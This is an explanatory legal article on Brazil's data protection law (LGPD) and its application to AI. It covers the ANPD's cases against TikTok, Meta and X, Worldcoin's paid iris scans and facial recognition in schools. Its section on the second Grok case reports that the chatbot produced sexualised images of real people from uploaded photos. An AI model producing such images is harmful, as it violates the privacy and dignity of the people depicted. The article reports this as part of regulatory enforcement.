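# Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and Its Application to Artificial Intelligence

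## The law, the constitutional right to data protection and the agency that enforces them

The Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Law 13,709 of 2018, is Brazil's general law on personal data. It sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may collect, store or use information about people, and the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces it. The LGPD does not mention artificial intelligence, but developers use personal data to build AI systems, and companies and governments use those systems to make decisions about people. Congress has not yet passed a statute on AI, so the LGPD is the main general law that Brazilian authorities apply to these systems.

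### A slow start

President Michel Temer signed the LGPD on 14 August 2018, a few weeks after the Senate passed it. He vetoed the articles that set up an enforcement body, arguing that only the president may propose new bodies within the executive. Four months later he created one through Provisional Measure 869, a type of presidential decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. Congress did so in July 2019, as Law 13,853.

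The LGPD originally gave companies 18 months to prepare. Provisional Measure 869 extended this to 24 months, so the law was due to take effect in August 2020. After the pandemic began, President Jair Bolsonaro issued Provisional Measure 959 in April 2020 to postpone that date to May 2021. The Senate struck out the postponement in late August, but the measure stayed in effect until the president signed what remained of it on 17 September. The LGPD took effect the next day.

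Law 14,010, an emergency statute of June 2020, delayed the LGPD's articles on sanctions until 1 August 2021, so for more than ten months the ANPD could not punish breaches of duties that were already in force. The delay still affects cases. TikTok has operated in Brazil since 2018, but the ANPD's *Relatório de Instrução (Pub) nº 2/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026), which sets out the investigators' case against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, counts the violation only from August 2021.

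### What the law covers

The consolidated text, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), defines personal data broadly as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom the law calls the data subject. This includes names, as well as IP addresses that can be traced to someone. Processing means any operation on such data, such as collection, classification or deletion. The controller is the person or organisation that makes the decisions about the processing.

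A controller needs one of the ten legal bases in Article 7 for everything it does with personal data. The best known is consent, and others include a legal obligation, the performance of a contract with the data subject, the protection of credit, and the controller's "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but does not apply where the data subject's fundamental rights outweigh it. A shorter and stricter list applies to sensitive data such as health, religion and biometrics. The law does not cover anonymised data unless someone could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort.

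Having a legal basis is not enough, because Article 6 adds principles that apply whatever the basis. These four matter most for AI:

- **Purpose.** The controller must process data for legitimate and specific ends that it has explained to the data subject, and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with them.
- **Necessity.** It must keep to the minimum that the purpose requires. Data that are irrelevant or excessive for that purpose breach the rule even if the purpose itself is lawful.
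- **Transparency.** People must get clear, precise and easily accessible information about the processing, though the law reserves trade and industrial secrets.
- **Non-discrimination.** Nobody may process data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory ends.

The LGPD's principles of purpose and necessity are hard to reconcile with training general AI models, because developers gather as much text or as many images as possible before anyone knows how people will use the model.

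Suppose a woman in Recife posts about her job and her back pain on a social network, and the company that runs it copies the post into the training data for a chatbot. Copying, storing and using the post are all processing under the LGPD. If a stranger later asks the chatbot about her and it describes her work and health, that is also processing, because it produces and communicates information about an identifiable person. The company needs a legal basis for both the training and the answer.

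It is less clear how the LGPD applies to a system that does not identify people by name. ByteDance argued that it did not classify people who watched the TikTok feed without an account, and only ran numerical calculations on their behaviour to recommend videos. The ANPD answered that even calculations that look anonymous can be personal data, especially when a company uses them to profile people or to shape what they see. If that reading holds, the LGPD covers the ordinary running of a recommendation system even when the system does not use names.

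The company in the Recife example could not avoid the LGPD by training its model in California. Under Article 3, the law applies if any one of three things is true: the processing happens in Brazil, it aims to offer goods or services to people there or to handle their data, or the data come from someone who was in Brazil when the data were collected. Article 61 lets the authorities serve papers on a foreign company through its branch or representative in Brazil. The main gap in coverage is an exemption for processing done exclusively for public security.

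Brazil's data protection system is close to the EU's. In January 2026, the European Commission found in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* that Brazil protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies in the EU can therefore send personal data to Brazil without further authorisation.

### A right in the Constitution

Before the LGPD took effect, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Brazilians already had a right to data protection. In April 2020 Bolsonaro issued Provisional Measure 954, which ordered telephone companies to give the national statistics office, the IBGE, the names, telephone numbers and addresses of all their customers. The IBGE wanted to interview people by phone because the pandemic had stopped door-to-door surveys. The Brazilian Bar Association and several political parties challenged the measure in a group of cases led by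 ADI 6387. An ADI is a suit that asks the Court to strike down a law without an individual dispute behind it. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure within a week of its publication, and in May the full Court upheld the suspension by ten votes to one.

The Court rejected the government's respectable argument that names and phone numbers are hardly secret, since printed directories used to carry them. It held that the Constitution's existing guarantees of liberty, privacy and the free development of personality cover data that identify a person, so the state must justify taking such data. The measure did not properly define how the IBGE would use the data or for what purpose. Without a defined purpose, the Court could not judge whether the IBGE needed every customer's details, when its surveys use samples. The measure also set out no safeguards against leaks or misuse, which mattered because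 the LGPD was not yet in force and no other statute filled the gap. The justices accepted that the pandemic was an emergency in which statistics were useful, but did not think this excused the measure's vagueness.

So the Court held the state to tests very like the LGPD's tests of purpose and necessity four months before the law took effect. Its reasoning also weakens a defence that AI developers might want to use, that everyday or half-public data need no protection.

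But this ruling was interim, and the justices had inferred the right from other clauses. Constitutional Amendment 115, of 10 February 2022, made it explicit by adding a right to the protection of personal data, "including in digital media", to Article 5, the Constitution's list of fundamental rights. The amendment also made the federal government responsible for supervising data protection and gave it the exclusive power to legislate on it.

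Because data protection is a constitutional right, it is harder to remove than the LGPD's provisions, which Congress can amend by an ordinary vote. A constitutional amendment needs three-fifths of each house in two separate votes, and the Constitution forbids amendments that would abolish individual rights. A party with standing can ask the Supreme Court to strike down a statute that severely weakens data protection, without having to derive the right from privacy as the challengers did in 2020. Constitutional status also leaves states and cities little room to write their own data protection codes. The right applies in areas where the LGPD does not, such as policing. On the European Commission's reading of the case law, any foreigner can invoke it, whether or not they live in Brazil.

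The amendment has limited day-to-day effect. Its new clause protects personal data "under the terms of the law", which leaves the detail to Congress. When the ANPD punishes a company, it cites articles of the LGPD.

### From an office in the Presidency to an agency

The ANPD began work only in November 2020, when its first president took office, with 36 posts and no permanent staff of its own, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It was part of the Presidency of the Republic. No one could overrule its technical decisions, but it relied on the Presidency for its budget and offices, which is an uncomfortable position for an agency that has to police the federal government's databases.

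In 2022 a provisional measure, which Congress converted into Law 14,460, made the ANPD an autonomous entity with a legal personality separate from the Presidency. It still relied on the Presidency for administrative support and then, from 2023, relied on the Ministry of Justice. Provisional Measure 1,317 of 17 September 2025 made it a regulatory agency of the same type as those for telecommunications and electricity. Congress confirmed the change in *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026). That law gives the ANPD financial as well as administrative autonomy and creates 200 posts for data protection specialists. It also gives those specialists powers that inspectors at other agencies already had, including the power to seize goods and to call the police if someone obstructs them. A decree of September 2025 had already put the ANPD in charge of a second law, the ECA Digital, on the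 protection of children online, so the new resources also have to cover a good deal of new work.

Under the LGPD, the agency can demand details of processing from public bodies, audit any controller, and require a controller to produce an impact report describing the risks of its processing and the measures against them. It can also issue preventive measures, which are orders to stop or correct processing during an investigation. The law firm TozziniFreire notes that these do not count as sanctions, but that a company that ignores them risks further measures or punishment.

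Article 52 sets out the sanctions, starting with a warning, publication of the offence, and the blocking or deletion of the data. A fine can reach 2% of the company's or group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, net of taxes, up to R$50 million per infraction. The ANPD can also impose daily fines, subject to the same cap, to press a company that is slow to comply. In the most severe cases, it can suspend a database or a processing activity for six months, renewable once, or prohibit the activity. Congress overrode a presidential veto in 2019 to keep the powers to suspend and prohibit in the law.

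Article 52 limits the ANPD's sanctions in two ways that matter a lot for AI. First, the ANPD may suspend or prohibit processing as a sanction only after it has imposed a milder penalty, such as a fine or a deletion order, in the same case. By then a developer may have finished training its model. The ANPD can order a preventive measure without an earlier penalty, which is probably why it used one in its best-known AI decision, the 2024 order that stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts. Second, the ANPD cannot fine public bodies. A state government that misuses facial recognition can still face warnings, deletion orders or suspension.

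### The TikTok fine

The R$50 million cap looks low for a large technology company. It was worth a little under US$10 million at the August 2026 exchange rate. Any group with more than R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue reaches the cap at 2%, so further revenue doesn't raise the maximum. The size of the penalty then depends on how many infractions the ANPD counts.

In the TikTok case it counted five. On 24 August 2026 the ANPD's head of enforcement signed the ANPD's *Despacho Decisório nº 27/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026), which fined ByteDance's Brazilian company R$153.8 million for its handling of children's and adolescents' data. The investigators' report breaks the sum down by conduct:

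| Violation | LGPD provision | Fine (R$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing minors' data in the feed without an account, with no valid legal basis | Art. 7 | 35,760,388.68 |
| Failing to prevent the processing of under-13s' data in that feed | Art. 6, VIII (prevention) | 35,760,388.68 |
| Registering minors with no valid legal basis | Art. 7 | 27,416,297.99 |
| Failing to prevent under-13s from registering | Art. 6, VIII (prevention) | 27,416,297.99 |
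| Failing to demonstrate that its safeguards worked | Art. 6, X (accountability) | 27,416,297.99 |
| **Total** | | **153,769,671.33** |

Each fine is well below the R$50 million cap, but the total is three times the cap because the ANPD reads "per infraction" to mean that it should calculate a fine for each separate offence and then add the fines together. The two fines under Article 7 together exceed R$50 million, so the ANPD does not apply the cap per article either. Its reading of the text is natural, but it makes the total depend heavily on what counts as a separate offence. The first two rows concern the same feed and many of the same children, and a company in ByteDance's position could argue that it is paying twice for one failure.

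The third row shows how a legal basis can fail. ByteDance said that it processed adolescents' data to perform its contract with them. Brazilian minors cannot make such a contract unless a parent or guardian represents or assists them, and TikTok had no adequate way to involve one at sign-up, so the contract was not a valid legal basis. The ANPD therefore also ordered ByteDance to delete the data of registered 13-to-18-year-olds whose position it does not regularise within 60 working days, with a daily fine of R$137,081.49 for non-compliance.

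ByteDance could appeal to the ANPD's board, or give up that right and pay 25% less. TikTok responded that the decision concerns an earlier period and ignores what the company has done since, according to *Understanding Brazil's $29.7 Million TikTok Fine Over Children's Data* (Dias, 2026). The objection has some merit, since the ANPD approved a compliance plan from ByteDance at the same time. But the company had removed some 7.75 million children's accounts in a single year, so it is hard to argue that the problem was marginal.

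### The backlog

Before August 2026 the ANPD had fined only one company, a small telemarketing firm that received two penalties totalling R$14,400 in 2023, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data protection watchdog fines TikTok*. The TikTok fine increased the ANPD's total fines more than ten-thousandfold, so it is a poor guide to how the agency normally acts.

In *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, Queiroz (2026) examined the review that the ANPD published in November 2026 for its sixth anniversary. By October, the agency had concluded eight of the 36 sanctioning cases it had opened since 2020, and the other 28 (78%) were still pending. It was also unclear from the review whether ByteDance had paid.

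The 78% figure probably makes the ANPD look slower than it is, because much of the backlog must be recent. The law firm BMA counted 24 sanctioning cases that the ANPD opened in the first seven months of 2026, although the two counts may not match exactly. The backlog is also less serious than it sounds, because 21 of the 36 cases came from one exercise. The ANPD checked whether 56 organisations had appointed a data protection officer and set up a channel for the public, then opened cases against those that did not reply.

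Enforcement has been slow. The TikTok case took almost five and a half years from the first complaint to the fine. Between July 2023 and June 2025 the ANPD received 9,629 complaints and petitions and opened 35 inspections and three sanctioning cases. Its staff has grown from 50 people in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, though Queiroz notes that most are on loan from other bodies or on temporary contracts. Rule-making has been slow too. Of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda for 2025–2026, the ANPD had finished or closed two by October, and the rules on AI, biometric data and data subjects' rights were still unfinished. For now, a company that wants to know whether it may train a model on Brazilians' data has to rely on the general words of the statute, the ANPD's guidance and the few cases the agency has decided.

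## Legitimate interest and the training of AI on personal data

A company that trains a model on the posts of a hundred million people cannot realistically ask each of them for consent, and it has no contract with people who appear only in users' photos. Legitimate interest is the legal basis that best fits this kind of training, and Meta relied on it when it began training its models on Brazilians' posts in 2024.

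### The three steps of the test

Under Article 7, the interest can be the controller's or a third party's, but the processing must be necessary for it and the data subject's fundamental rights must not outweigh it. Article 10 adds that the purpose must be legitimate and arise from a concrete situation, and that the controller may use only the data that are strictly necessary and must be open about what it does. The ANPD's 2024 guide on legitimate interest turns these rules into a balancing test for controllers to carry out and document. *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, by the lawyers Lima and Augustini, divides the test into three steps. The company in the Recife example would have to pass all three before it trained its chatbot on the woman's post.

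1. **Purpose.** The company needs a lawful interest, specific enough for someone to check the other two steps against it. The interest can be commercial, since Article 10 gives the promotion of the controller's own activities as an example. Building a chatbot for sale would probably qualify, but "developing AI" with no described use probably would not.
2. **Necessity.** The company must need these data for that purpose. This step is awkward for AI training, because the model would be no worse without the woman's post. The same is true of every other post, yet without all of them there is no model. A developer will want to ask whether it needs a large body of Brazilian Portuguese, and a regulator whether it needs people's names, faces and ailments. The words "strictly necessary" favour the regulator's question, so a developer that has not tried to filter its data is in a weak position.
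3. **Balancing.** The company weighs its interest against the woman's rights and what she could reasonably expect. Her expectations depend on her relationship with the company, the kind of data, and what it told her when it collected them. Safeguards such as clear notice and an easy opt-out also count here, and can rescue processing that would otherwise fail.

But the woman's post mentions her back pain, which is health data. Article 11, which lists the legal bases for processing sensitive data such as this, does not include legitimate interest. On a strict reading, the company cannot rely on legitimate interest for that part of the post, however good its safeguards are.

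Consent lets a person decide before the processing starts and withdraw later, whereas under legitimate interest the company decides, and anyone who does nothing stays included. Lima and Augustini put a lot of weight on the right to object in Article 18, but that right covers processing without consent only if the controller has breached the law. An opt-out open to everyone is therefore better seen as a safeguard that helps a company pass the third step than as a right that people have in every case.

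### Data that people have made public

Developers have to justify training AI on personal data even if they use only public posts, as they often argue they do. Article 7 waives consent for data that the data subject has "manifestly" made public, but it preserves that person's rights and the LGPD's principles. It also allows new uses of public data if the new purpose is legitimate and specific. The waiver does not cover a photo that a friend of the data subject posted, because the data subject did not make it public.

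In January 2026, the ANPD applied the rule to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in a technical note (ANPD, 2026). Grok was producing sexualised images from people's photos, and the investigators found no compatibility between the original sharing of the photos and the resulting images. That case was easy, but training a language model is harder to judge because a single post contributes very little to a system that may never mention the post's author.

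### The case against Meta

On 22 May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide so it could train its generative AI on what people published on Facebook and Instagram, including photos and captions but not private messages. The change was due to take effect on 26 June. Meta paused the plan in the EU on 14 June, after the Irish regulator objected, but went ahead in Brazil. The consumer group Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD on the day the policy took effect.

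On 2 July, the ANPD's board ordered Meta to stop, adopting a vote by one of its directors, Miriam Wimmer. Wimmer found "strong indications" that legitimate interest did not cover the training. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) quotes this passage with approval. Strong indications are enough for a preventive measure, but they are not a finding that Meta broke the law.

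Wimmer's first argument was that posts, photos and videos can reveal people's politics, religion or sex life, and that legitimate interest is unavailable for such sensitive data. This is plainly true of Facebook. But any large collection of ordinary writing will mention somebody's illness or vote, so the argument, taken strictly, rules out legitimate interest for almost all general-purpose language models. A developer could reply that Article 11 covers ordinary data only when the processing reveals something sensitive and may harm the person, and that training on billions of posts normally does neither. Meta's public statement did not address the point.

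Wimmer then argued that Meta would fail even without sensitive data, because its users could not have expected this use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the ANPD reasoned that people had shared the information mainly to keep in touch with friends and family, and had posted much of it long before the policy changed. Meta replied, in a statement that Rede Onda Digital reproduced, that it was not alone in training AI and was more transparent than many companies that use public content. This is a poor answer on expectations, because what other developers do out of sight is little evidence of what a Facebook user foresaw in 2014. The answer may be better for newer posts, and the ANPD's argument strongest for old ones, since someone who posts in 2026 has probably heard that platforms train AI on users' posts.

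Despite Meta's claim to be transparent, the ANPD also thought it had likely breached Article 10's transparency rule, whether or not it could rely on legitimate interest. The ANPD noted that Meta had told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of it only by looking at the updated policy in Meta's privacy centre.

Opting out was also harder in Brazil than in Europe, taking eight steps rather than three clicks by Lima and Augustini's count. A Brazilian on Instagram had to open the profile menu, scroll down to "About", choose the privacy policy, open a second menu, select "other policies and articles", find the page on generative AI, follow a link, and fill in a form giving reasons for objecting. Oneindia's *Brazil Stops Meta from Using Local Data to Train AI Models* reports that Meta said users could opt out and the ANPD answered that the option was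 not accessible enough. In its 2021 review of WhatsApp's privacy policy, the agency had already recommended that Meta make it easier for people to exercise their rights.

Finally, the training data included children's personal data. Article 14 requires any processing of minors' data to serve their best interests, and Meta did not explain in its policy how the training would benefit children or what would protect them. Lima and Augustini argue that Meta needed specific consent from a parent, while the Future of Privacy Forum says that a company can rely on legitimate interest for children's data if it documents how it weighed their best interests against its own. The ANPD is closer to the second view. It accepted in a 2023 statement that any of the LGPD's legal bases can apply to minors as long as their best interests prevail. This may not help developers much in practice, because it is hard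 to name a benefit that children get from having their photos in a training set.

Evidence supported the worry about children. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. It had checked less than 0.0001% of the dataset, so the real number is probably much higher. These photos came from the open web, though, and are evidence of the industry's practices more than of what was in Meta's own training data.

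### From suspension to compliance plan

According to Campos Thomaz Advogados' *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data*, the order covered all of Meta's products and extended to people who did not use them but whose data Meta might hold. Meta had five working days to remove the section on AI training from its policy and file a signed declaration that the processing had stopped. The fine for non-compliance was R$50,000 a day, or about R$18 million a year. That is a trivial sum for Meta, so the threat of further measures and the publicity probably mattered more.

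Meta asked the ANPD to lift the order or at least allow more time. On 10 July the board upheld it, following a vote by another director, Joacil Rael. Meta had described measures to reduce the risks, but had given no date for them and no evidence that any were in place. The board gave Meta five more working days to submit the declaration, accepting that for technical reasons it could not confirm by the first deadline that the processing had fully stopped.

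Meta then suspended its generative AI features in Brazil. The website TRPlane describes this as a response to the ban on training, but the ban did not require Meta to withdraw any product. It is unclear whether Meta was being cautious or putting pressure on the regulator.

On 30 August the ANPD approved a compliance plan and lifted the order, except for the data of people under 18. According to Digital Policy Alert and the Future of Privacy Forum, Meta undertook to:

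- notify Facebook and Instagram users by email and in the apps, at least 30 days before the new processing began;
- explain the training more precisely in its privacy notice and in banners on its privacy page;
- tell people that they could object, and give both users and non-users a direct link to a simpler form;
- keep data from the accounts of under-18s out of the training;
- pseudonymise data (replace direct identifiers such as names) before the main training, and guard against attempts to re-identify people.

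The published decision does not contain the full plan. For example, it does not explain how Meta would recognise a child in an adult's photo, and a ban on data from minors' accounts does not obviously cover such photos. Brazilian parents post many pictures of their children, so this could be a large gap.

### What the outcome settled

Meta could resume training on adults' data under the plan's conditions but could not use minors' data. The ANPD did not decide whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for training AI. It expressly left that question, including the treatment of sensitive data, to the inspection that continued after the order ended.

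The plan also answers some of Wimmer's arguments much better than others. It deals directly with the poor notice and the awkward form. It partly addresses expectations, since users who get an email and 30 days to object can hardly be surprised by what follows, but non-users get no email. It does little to answer Wimmer's first argument, which concerns sensitive data. Pseudonymisation can remove a name from a post about a cancer diagnosis, but the diagnosis remains, and Article 11 does not allow legitimate interest as a basis for processing sensitive data, however much notice people get.

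The ANPD would argue that a preventive measure is meant to avert serious harm during an investigation, and that the plan had reduced the risk enough. This argument is coherent, but training is very hard to reverse, so provisional permission to train has much the same effect as final permission.

Approval of the plan does not protect Meta from a later penalty, and the ANPD could in principle still fine it for what it did in the summer of 2024. In her vote in the TikTok case, director Lorena Coutinho distinguished approving a compliance plan from later checking whether the company has carried it out and whether it works (ANPD, 2026). ByteDance was also working under a plan when the ANPD fined it for its earlier conduct.

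The inspection was still open when the ANPD (2025) issued a technical note on requests by Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, to take part. The note proposed general rules for outside groups, which would normally get one submission per case and see only the public documents. The inspection appears to have reached no final decision by late 2026, and there is little sign that one is coming soon.

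In November 2026, a Brazilian court barred Meta from collecting the content of news outlets linked to three press associations to train AI, according to Executive Digest's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026). The order protects press content. The ANPD has not given individual adults comparable protection since it lifted the suspension.

### X and Grok

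In July 2024, the same month as the Meta order, the ANPD began looking into X's use of posts to train Grok. X then announced a new privacy policy, effective 15 November, under which it would share users' posts for AI training. The ANPD told Agência Brasil (2024) that it might take further measures if it found a risk of significant harm.

The ANPD ordered X to change its practices on 13 December, but was more lenient than with Meta. X had five days to stop training on the data of under-18s but could continue training on adults' data. MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024) reports that X also had to disable the data-sharing option for minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data*, whose title names the wrong company, lists the other terms. X had to delete the phrase "for any purpose" from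 its terms, which obviously failed the first step of the test. It also had to clarify whether its balancing test and impact report applied to Brazil, because both referred to processing in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK.

Within six months, the ANPD had gone from stopping all training to stopping only training on minors' data and asking for better documentation for the rest. The Meta settlement probably explains the change, because the agency would have struggled to justify a complete ban for another company after letting Meta train on adults' posts under conditions. The exclusion of minors' data is therefore the closest thing to a consistent rule in the ANPD's decisions on training, and the agency reached it without deciding the general question about legitimate interest.

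The second Grok case was about the model's output. In January 2026 the federal deputy Erika Hilton, Idec and others complained that people were using Grok to undress women and children in photos. Between 9 and 16 January, ANPD staff tested free versions of Grok with pictures of a colleague. When they asked for a nude of a named person without supplying a photo, Grok blurred the result and did not remove the blur when asked. But when they uploaded a real photo, it changed the person's clothes and put them in an intimate, sexualised setting.

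The investigators' note contains two arguments that matter beyond this case. The first is that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so making one needs a legal basis. The second is that X's rules had banned non-consensual sexual images, including faces placed on other people's naked bodies, since before Grok existed, so users could expect X not to process their photos in a way that exposed them to such images. In the Meta case, users' expectations came from their reasons for posting, whereas here they came from the company's promises, which are much easier to prove.

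X replied that its Brazilian subsidiary, its parent company and xAI, which runs Grok, were separate legal entities, and that the @Grok account was like any other user's. It also said that it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts, and that it had blocked such images worldwide on 20 January. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists then tested Grok on photos of themselves in two rounds, the second a week after 20 January, and got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts overall.

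The authorities were not persuaded either. On 11 February the ANPD and the National Consumer Secretariat ordered X to prevent such images in every version of Grok and to document within five working days that its measures worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*. Federal prosecutors separately required monthly reports. The ANPD has since extended its monitoring to other companies, asking AI application providers and app stores about their safeguards (ANPD, 2026).

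According to the January note, the inquiry into Grok's training was still a separate proceeding from this case. Neither that inquiry nor the one into Meta has yet produced a public ruling on legitimate interest.

### Scraped data and trained models

Both training cases concern platforms that used their own users' posts. Many developers use web scraping, the automated copying of pages from across the internet, and have no relationship with the people whose data they collect. They cannot email those people or send them a notification, so the safeguards that satisfied the ANPD in Meta's case are mostly unavailable to them. In the Meta decision, the ANPD did not address whether it matters if data come from the company's own platform or from elsewhere. Developers who scrape seem to have a weaker case on notice and people's expectations, though they could still filter out names and faces or honour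 websites' requests not to be copied.

The ANPD postponed its guidance on scraping from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but it carried out four enforcement activities on scraping and data aggregators, one more than planned. Its study of generative AI, published in November 2024 as part of its *Radar Tecnológico* series, surveys the technology and does not set out an official position that a developer could rely on.

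The ANPD has also not settled what happens to personal data after a model has been trained on them. Meta's policy took effect six days before the order, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the decisions do not make clear whether Meta had already used Brazilians' data by then, or what would happen to those data if it had. Deleting a post from a training set is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is hard because training spreads that influence across billions of parameters. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the post, which a company is unlikely to do for one objection. Other removal techniques require less computation but give weaker guarantees.

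X told the ANPD that it had measures against memorisation, where a model reproduces its training data, and against model inversion, where an attacker extracts the data from the model. If those risks are real enough to need safeguards, some personal data can survive training, and an opt-out made after training will not reliably remove that data. A developer might argue that a late opt-out doesn't matter because a trained model contains statistics and no longer holds anyone's post, but X's submissions make that hard to accept as a general rule.

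## Consent, necessity and biometric data

A scan of a face or an iris is sensitive data, so a company or school needs a legal basis under Article 11 to use one.

### The rules for biometric data

Article 5 of the LGPD lists biometric data as sensitive but does not define the term. The ANPD uses a 2019 decree's definition, which covers measurable traits of the body or behaviour that allow automated recognition, such as fingerprints, irises, face shape, voice and the way a person walks.

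In a technical note on Paraná's schools, the ANPD (2026) explained how facial recognition turns a picture into biometric data. The software finds a face, corrects its size and angle, and measures features such as the position of the eyes, nose and mouth. It can store these measurements as a template and compare later images with it. A class photo on a school wall is probably ordinary personal data until someone runs it through such software. The template needs more protection than a password because people can't replace their faces after a leak.

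Article 11 allows the processing of sensitive data if the data subject, or a legal guardian, consents. Without consent, the processing must be indispensable for one of these purposes:

- meeting the controller's legal or regulatory obligations;
- sharing data that the public administration needs to carry out policies set out in laws or regulations;
- studies by research bodies, with anonymised data where possible;
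- exercising rights, including under a contract or in legal proceedings;
- protecting someone's life or physical safety;
- protecting health, in procedures by health professionals, health services or health authorities;
- preventing fraud and keeping the data subject safe when electronic systems identify people, unless that person's fundamental rights prevail.

Consent must be free, informed and unequivocal. The person must have a real choice and be able to refuse, the controller must explain what it will do with the data and why, and silence does not count as consent. For sensitive data, consent must also be specific to stated purposes and highlighted, so the controller cannot bury the request in its general terms. The controller has to prove that it obtained valid consent.

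The word "indispensable" makes the principle of necessity stricter for sensitive data, so convenience is not enough to justify processing it. In the Paraná note, the ANPD expected the controller to show that the technology suits the purpose, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no less intrusive method works comparably well.

### Payment for iris scans

Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs the World project, formerly Worldcoin. The project scans people's irises to issue a World ID, a digital credential meant to prove that its holder is a unique human being. In Brazil, it gave people cryptocurrency after the scan. São Paulo's state prosecutors say that more than 400,000 people in the city took part, for rewards worth R$300 to R$700 (Gonçalves, 2026, *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*). The rewards were worth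 roughly a fifth to a half of the monthly minimum wage.

The ANPD opened an inspection in November 2024, and on 23 January 2025 it ordered the company to stop paying for scans. The order, covered in The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens*, still allowed the company to scan people who agreed without payment.

The ANPD argued mainly that the payment meant consent was not entirely free. Director Sabbat's vote, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025), quotes the earlier reasoning of Miriam Wimmer, who had also written the first Meta vote. Wimmer argued that money was often the main or only reason people agreed to the scan, and that they gave little thought to its risks or purpose. The pressure is greater for someone who needs the money at once. Sabbat added that the company had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts and places that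 many poor people pass through. The investigators also stressed that the processing was irreversible, so a person who later regretted agreeing could not fully undo it.

Wimmer also doubted that consent was informed, because many people did not seem to know that the company was using their data to build a global digital identity. Clearer information could fix this problem, but not the separate problem of people who understand the risk and accept it because they need money for rent.

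A reasonable objection to the first argument is that people take paid work because they need money, and the law does not usually treat their agreement as invalid. If any payment made consent unfree, a shop discount in exchange for a customer's data would also be hard to defend. But the ANPD relied on the combination of payment, poverty, sensitive data and an irreversible scan, not on payment alone, and did not say how much weight it gave each factor. A company that offers a small reward for less sensitive data therefore can't tell much from this case.

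Tools for Humanity appealed on 27 January, and the order did not bind it while the appeal was pending. The board rejected the appeal on 10 February. On 6 March the company tried again, arguing that there was no reason for a preventive measure and that it had separated the payment from the scan. Users would have to install a separate mini-app to claim the cryptocurrency, which the company would release gradually as they used its service. It also proposed replacing consent with the fraud-prevention basis in Article 11.

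Another director, Miola (2025), rejected both changes in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*. People would still receive money after a scan, and the ANPD had ordered the company to suspend the payment, not just separate it from the scan. A controller can change its legal basis only for genuine reasons, such as a change in the purpose or the data, and neither had changed. The company had also weakened its own case by writing that consent best protected people. Miola left open whether fraud prevention could have been a valid basis from the start.

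The board adopted this vote on 24 March, the day before the company had planned to resume, and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance, as in the Meta case. At that rate, the fines would have taken 1,000 days to reach the R$50 million cap, although Miola noted that the board could raise the daily amount.

In May the company proposed a referral scheme. A person would receive nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours could invite friends and earn cryptocurrency for each friend who was scanned. The ANPD's enforcement staff thought this complied with the order, since it seemed to break the direct link between a person's scan and their reward. Sabbat disagreed, arguing that the company would still be paying for the collection of biometric data, but paying the person who made the referral instead of the person scanned. The board sided with him in August.

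The staff's argument had some merit, because the friend would not be paid for the scan. But the friend could then earn money by inviting others, and only people who had been scanned could join the scheme, so the scan would in effect have been a condition of earning that money. Sabbat also voted cautiously, finding too little evidence that the new model removed the risk and sending the full analysis back to the staff.

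These decisions were all preliminary and did not settle whether the consent people had already given was valid, or whether the company's anonymisation works. By the August vote, the company had stopped operating in Brazil. In July 2026 the São Paulo prosecutors sued it for R$240 million, about R$600 for each person they say it scanned, in a case that also involves Amazon's cloud business in Brazil. Gonçalves reports that the company denies wrongdoing.

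### Facial recognition in Paraná's schools

Paraná's education department used facial recognition to take attendance. Schools registered each pupil with three photos. Teachers then photographed the class, and the software identified the pupils and recorded who was present. Celepar, the state's IT company, and Valid, a private contractor, processed the data. The department told the ANPD that in 2021 the operation covered 2,136 schools, about one million pupils and more than 100,000 staff. It gave no later figures, although it said the system became permanent only in May 2023.

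The state's main defence was that the system saved teachers' time. It also said that automatic attendance reduced fraud and paper costs and helped schools follow up absences. These are legitimate aims, and saving a minute or two in every lesson could add up to a lot of teaching time. But the ANPD found no study done after the system was introduced that showed it had saved any time.

The department also had trouble naming a legal basis. It cited several for the same purpose:

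- **A legal obligation.** Schools must record attendance, but no rule required the department to do so with biometric data. Its own resolution of May 2023 imposed facial registration on pupils, and the ANPD did not accept this as an obligation on the controller.
- **Public policy.** Article 11 requires a policy set out in a law or regulation. The ANPD held that a resolution by the state's education secretary ranks too low, because the secretary would then be writing the rules for the department's own use of sensitive data.
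- **The protection of children.** The best-interests rule in Article 14 adds a condition to the legal bases and is not one itself.

The department also had parents sign a consent form, although it claimed not to need their consent. The ANPD considered this misleading, since a parent might reasonably think they could refuse.

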